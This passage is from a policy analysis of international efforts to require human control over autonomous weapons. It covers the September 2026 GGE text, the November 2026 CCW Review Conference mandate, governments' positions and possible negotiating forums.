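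If states also deposited a fingerprint of the software, an inspection after an incident could reveal much less about the weapon. Inspectors could ask the owner to run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software and see whether it selects the bus again. They would not need to read the code. The owner's cleared experts could operate the equipment, and screens could hide the parts unrelated to the strike.

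Governments would probably accept such inspections only from allies, or after a war. Even allies may draw different lessons, as American and British investigators did after the 2003 Tornado shootdown. During a war, an attacker has strong reasons to refuse, and may deny that the weapon was its own.

### Whether national reviews are enough

Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, writes that Britain considers existing law sufficient and new regulation unnecessary. In 2024 the UK Government told the United Nations that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and pointed to international humanitarian law and the existing regulatory framework.

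There is a good case for relying on national reviewers. They can order changes before production and examine secret designs that no foreigner will see. A treaty would not make software easier to inspect, and a government that skips its legal reviews today could also lie about complying with a new rule.

The Panel nevertheless told delegates that national reviews could not deal with the issue on their own. Its comparison supports this, since even the parties to Additional Protocol I differ greatly in how they review weapons. A more basic problem is that Article 36 only requires states to determine whether the law prohibits a weapon. If a government believes IHL does not require human control as such, its lawyers may have no grounds to reject a munition that nobody can recall, provided it can hit lawful targets in some circumstances. More thorough reviews would not change this, because the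 reviewers would still lack a standard to apply.

Article 36's *Evaluating human control* (2017) combines the two approaches by treating stronger national reviews as one way to carry out a duty under a future treaty. The treaty would set the standard, and each state's reviewers would apply it to designs that only they can see. This seems the best arrangement available. It would make the most difference in countries whose reviewers are conscientious but have no rule on human control. In a country that hardly reviews its weapons, it might change little until an accident forced an inquiry.

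## How to get the rule and its documents agreed by states

National reviewers need a standard of human control to apply, and only governments can agree on one. In September 2026 the GGE adopted the final version of its rolling text, and in November the parties to the CCW met to decide what to do with it.

### What the September text kept and lost

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had steered it through thirty days of formal meetings since 2024. On the last day, 4 September, it was still doubtful whether the United States and Russia would let the group agree on anything, as Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported. The group adopted the text by consensus that night. The chair outlined it to the CCW's parties a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High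 Contracting Parties*, and Human Rights Watch listed what the last round of bargaining had removed. Set against the Panel's proposal, the result looks like this:

| The Panel's proposal | The September text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general rule requiring human control | Requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law | Present, but open to loose readings |
| Situational understanding | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects; the words on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are gone | Weakened |
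| Options for intervention | A list of control measures, including one on mission parameters | Partly present |
| A duty to design for control | No reference to design or development; legal reviews and other measures over the weapon's life remain | Missing as a separate duty |
| Documents that fill in the rule | None in the chair's outline | Missing |
| A standing expert body | None in the chair's outline | Missing |

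The general rule survived, but the phrase "human judgement and control" in an earlier draft became "control and human judgment". In the debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel preferred the new order because the older phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel thinks they can also exercise judgment through the weapon's design, the limits they set and the decision to activate it. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. Greece could accept the new order because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Since all three governments can accept the same words, those words probably don't settle whether anyone must be able to stop a munition after launch.

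One proposed amendment, apparently Ireland's, came much closer to the Panel's options for intervention. Under it, the people responsible would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this implied constant human control, which was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. That is a good objection to making an operator approve every shot, but it is weak against a stop command, because the crew of a ship's gun can block fire to the north when a helicopter is returning from there, even if they can't assess each missile. Türkiye still sided with Singapore on the final day, stating for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

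Delegations also disagreed on whether the listed measures were duties. In a statement to the group, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked it to keep the assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada wanted the measures to be optional, or at least denied that they were "existing or cumulative obligations". The ICRC held that all the measures were necessary and already very general, with no maximum area or duration. The ICRC is right that such general measures would require little if states could also choose among them. A weapon whose operator can change the target list but can't deactivate it satisfies one measure, yet the operator still can't prevent a bad strike.

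The United States and Russia forced negotiators to drop another safeguard, a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

The worst loss for the Panel's proposal is the July draft's paragraph on design. It required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes, and called for tests in realistic and variable conditions. The chair says the adopted text still covers several stages of a weapon's life and still requires that people can understand the weapon's anticipated effects. But someone could understand those effects before launch and be unable to see what the weapon does afterwards. The paragraph on legal reviews would be the main constraint on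 a manufacturer who leaves out the radio receiver, and Türkiye stated that each country conducts these reviews according to its own obligations. Türkiye, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the treaty duty to conduct them.

The December 2025 version allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The July draft had already dropped this limit, which was the main protection for a requisitioned truck that has gone back to carrying a family. The ICRC tried to restore the limit and to add a ban on weapons that target people. Several delegations also asked to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which would have been useful because a cap on strikes limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake.

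The definition held up better. Before the group adopted it, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected versions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A navy therefore can't exclude a gun from the definition by calling it defensive. The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If an officer sends a munition after a column of ten vehicles and the munition selects which one to hit, the text apparently doesn't treat it as an autonomous weapon, even if one of the vehicles is an ambulance. A rule covering every use of force, like the specimen rule based on the Panel's requirements, would still apply.

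It is also uncertain what the text commits anyone to. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" restates obligations a state already has, and that the text is not a step towards a treaty. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that it decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Austria told the other parties that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations. Austria and the campaigners still called the text a solid basis, and they had reason to, since rejecting it would have left the November conference with nothing to build on.

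### What the Review Conference decided

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The number passed 70 when a group of African states joined during the GGE's March 2026 session, which the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) followed. By September 2026 it was 76, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128).

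*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for a treaty that were proposed before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The article also reports a vote on 29 October in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, in which 163 countries called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

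The conference, held from 16 to 21 November, gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The parties did not decide whether this will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the GGE is to recommend one or the other, and the parties will decide once the drafting is finished.

A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty, as it did for the UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime. But that committee's mandate named a convention, whereas the mandate here names only an instrument. It keeps Schialer's two-year schedule but not his word "protocol".

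Journalists and officials described this outcome in opposite ways. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that the talks collapsed after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The states failed to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty, which an overwhelming majority of them wanted. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) likewise treats the decision as a postponement to 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ministry was comparing the result with the previous mandate, which let the group formulate only "elements of an instrument", whereas the group may now write the instrument itself.

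Both descriptions are accurate. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat who said that the military powers had put up many obstacles, yet a protocol was still possible and the new mandate was short. The change helps the Panel's proposal a little. A group that writes an instrument can decide what goes in the general rule and what goes in the annexes, which made little sense when the group was only drafting a list of elements. But the group could also spend two years revising a text that binds no state.

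### Where the governments stand

Russia told the parties in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It still accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods" of that control, which leaves little room for shared documents. Russia also said that the GGE should remain a forum for discussions and that taking the subject to another body would be counterproductive.

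Løvold reports that before the conference the United States had made clear that it wanted open-ended discussions instead of negotiations, and voluntary guidelines instead of a protocol. This position leaves more room for the Panel's further documents than Russia's does, because the United States objects to making them binding, not to writing them. American policy already has rules on interfaces, testing and senior approval that a common guideline could borrow.

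China's position is less clear. It welcomed the September report, supported the development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It was not among the five countries that voted against negotiations in October. None of this commits China to a binding text, and a protocol based on its own narrow definition of unacceptable weapons would require it to give up very little.

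European governments took different positions on the mandate. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven, and Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve anything. Norway, which was outside the group, called for a "strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Britain wanted a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the September consensus. Because Russia and the United States opposed a treaty, Britain's condition in practice meant leaving open whether the outcome would be legally binding.

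The 163 votes in October were for negotiating "an instrument", which could be voluntary, so they may not all have been votes for a treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, gives about 100. If most of the 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up a large majority of its members. That would be enough to adopt a treaty in almost any body that decides by vote, but the CCW works by consensus.

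### Four routes to an agreement

The forum determines who can veto the rule, and also who can revise the documents under it later.

| Route | Who adopts it | Who updates the documents | Are the main military powers bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | The CCW's parties, by consensus | The states that have joined the protocol | Only those that join |
| Non-binding text | The CCW's parties, or any group of governments | The same governments | No, though some may follow it |
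| General Assembly process | UN members, by majority if they choose | The members of the resulting treaty | Only those that join; Russia and the United States seem unlikely to |
| Treaty among willing states | The governments taking part | Its members, by majority if the treaty allows it | Probably none at first |

A CCW protocol is the only one of these options on the conference's agenda. Its advantage is that Russia, China, the United States, Israel and Ukraine all take part in the talks, with military lawyers who know the weapons. Consensus on a text would not by itself bind them, because each state decides whether to join a protocol, which takes effect once twenty have joined. A military power could therefore spend two years weakening the text and then decline to join.

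A protocol would make the further documents easier to adopt, because under the CCW only states that have joined a protocol may adopt amendments to it. If Russia allowed a short general rule to be adopted as a protocol but did not join it, Russia could not formally block a later annex on ships' guns. The members could still fall into the habit of deciding by consensus, so the protocol should say from the start that they can revise technical annexes by a qualified majority or by treating silence as consent, as with some changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States would probably resist such a clause because they can also see what it would allow.

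Governments could agree on a non-binding text sooner than a treaty, and the United States might take part. The Panel wanted much of the detail in this form. There is a precedent for armed forces stating shared practices without a treaty, since more than fifty governments have endorsed the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Guidance can matter if ministries copy it into contracts and training manuals. In a war, however, a government can drop a voluntary commitment immediately, just when jamming makes it tempting to remove the operator. A voluntary text adopted in the CCW would also need consensus for every revision, so it would be as slow as a treaty without being legally binding.

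The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can veto a text. It held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists sessions on security, ethics and technology as well as law. The dozens of countries outside the CCW can take part fully in the Assembly. The Assembly could also deal with police and border forces, which the September text does not cover because negotiators narrowed it to the law of armed conflict. So far, however, the Assembly has used its majority to send the matter back to Geneva, asking the CCW in October's resolution to negotiate rather than starting a negotiation in New York.

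The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, suggests how the two forums could work in sequence. In March 2013 a UN conference working by consensus finished a text, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. A few days later supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, though China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it. This method needs a text that most countries already regard as finished, which is a good reason to work seriously in the GGE until 2028 even if one expects a veto at the end. The danger is that negotiators will weaken the text to avoid that veto, leaving the majority to vote on a compromise made for countries that reject it anyway.

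Willing states could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could write a strong rule with a duty on design, set up an expert board and adopt documents by majority. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those earlier treaties. A new treaty could still affect them if they stayed out, because manufacturers that want to sell to its members would have to build weapons with a stop command and a proper display. This pressure on manufacturers is weaker for autonomous functions than for mines, since a company can sell one version of the software to members and another to everyone else.

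This route has looked riskier since 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Countries in that position would hesitate to give up autonomous drones while Russia keeps them. A duty to keep weapons under human control is less restrictive than a total ban, because it lets them keep missile defence and drones that home in on a target a person has chosen. Supporters of a treaty would have to make that case to defence ministries as well as diplomats.

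States could agree the general rule in one forum and its documents in another. A majority could put the rule into a treaty through the General Assembly, while the GGE or a group of armed forces works on guidance for particular weapons. The United States might contribute to guidance on ship defence even if it refused the treaty. Treaty members would then need the right to reject guidance that falls short of their rule, because otherwise countries outside the treaty would in effect write its exceptions.

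Supporters should give the CCW its two years, mostly because no other forum would bring the main producers into negotiations. Meanwhile, they should openly prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Belgium warned before the conference that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Russia's dislike of other forums suggests that it values its veto in the CCW, so a credible plan to leave may be the majority's best means of pressure.

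### Sauer's three steps since 2021

In 2021 Sauer proposed a gradual path to regulation. States would first agree on the principle of human control, then share case studies of how they apply it, and finally set standards for different contexts. Five years later, states have largely agreed on the principle but have done very little to share case studies or set standards.

Agreement on the principle has broadened. In 2019 the GGE called human judgement essential, and in 2026 it also accepted control and a list of measures. But governments interpreted the principle differently as they adopted it. The ICRC told the group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself, and Switzerland, Ireland and France had made similar points. Israel considers control through design and planning sufficient. The Panel would say that an operator also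 needs to see what is happening and be able to stop it. These views all count as support for human control, but they would lead to different decisions about a munition that nobody can recall.

Sauer's second step could bring out such differences. Some of this has happened. Britain, Australia and the United States have submitted papers on how they review weapons, and SIPRI had experts work through two imaginary munitions in 2024, but governments did not explain in either case, weapon by weapon, who decides what and when. Secrecy is only part of the reason, since Phalanx and Patriot have been in service for decades and their accidents are public. In the exchange between Ireland and Singapore, the group argued over "throughout the operation of the system" in the abstract, when an hour with the timeline of one missile attack would have shown which interventions are possible.

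The third step has hardly begun. Sauer, like the Panel, wanted states to recognise differences between contexts so that they could set a suitable standard for each. But in the September debate, Canada argued that the measures should depend on context so that states can respond "in accordance with their particular circumstances", which would leave the standard to each government. States may have found it easy to agree on the word "context" because it supports both positions.

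Sauer's order still seems right, but he assumed that countries that accepted the principle would want to apply it together. Russia accepts the principle but refuses to apply it jointly. Case studies won't change Russia's position, but they might help with governments like Singapore's, whose objection was practical. The GGE could use its first session in 2027 to examine three or four known weapons, starting with a frigate's missile-defence gun, and ask every delegation what the crew must be able to see and stop. The answers would form the first draft of an annex, whichever forum eventually adopts it.
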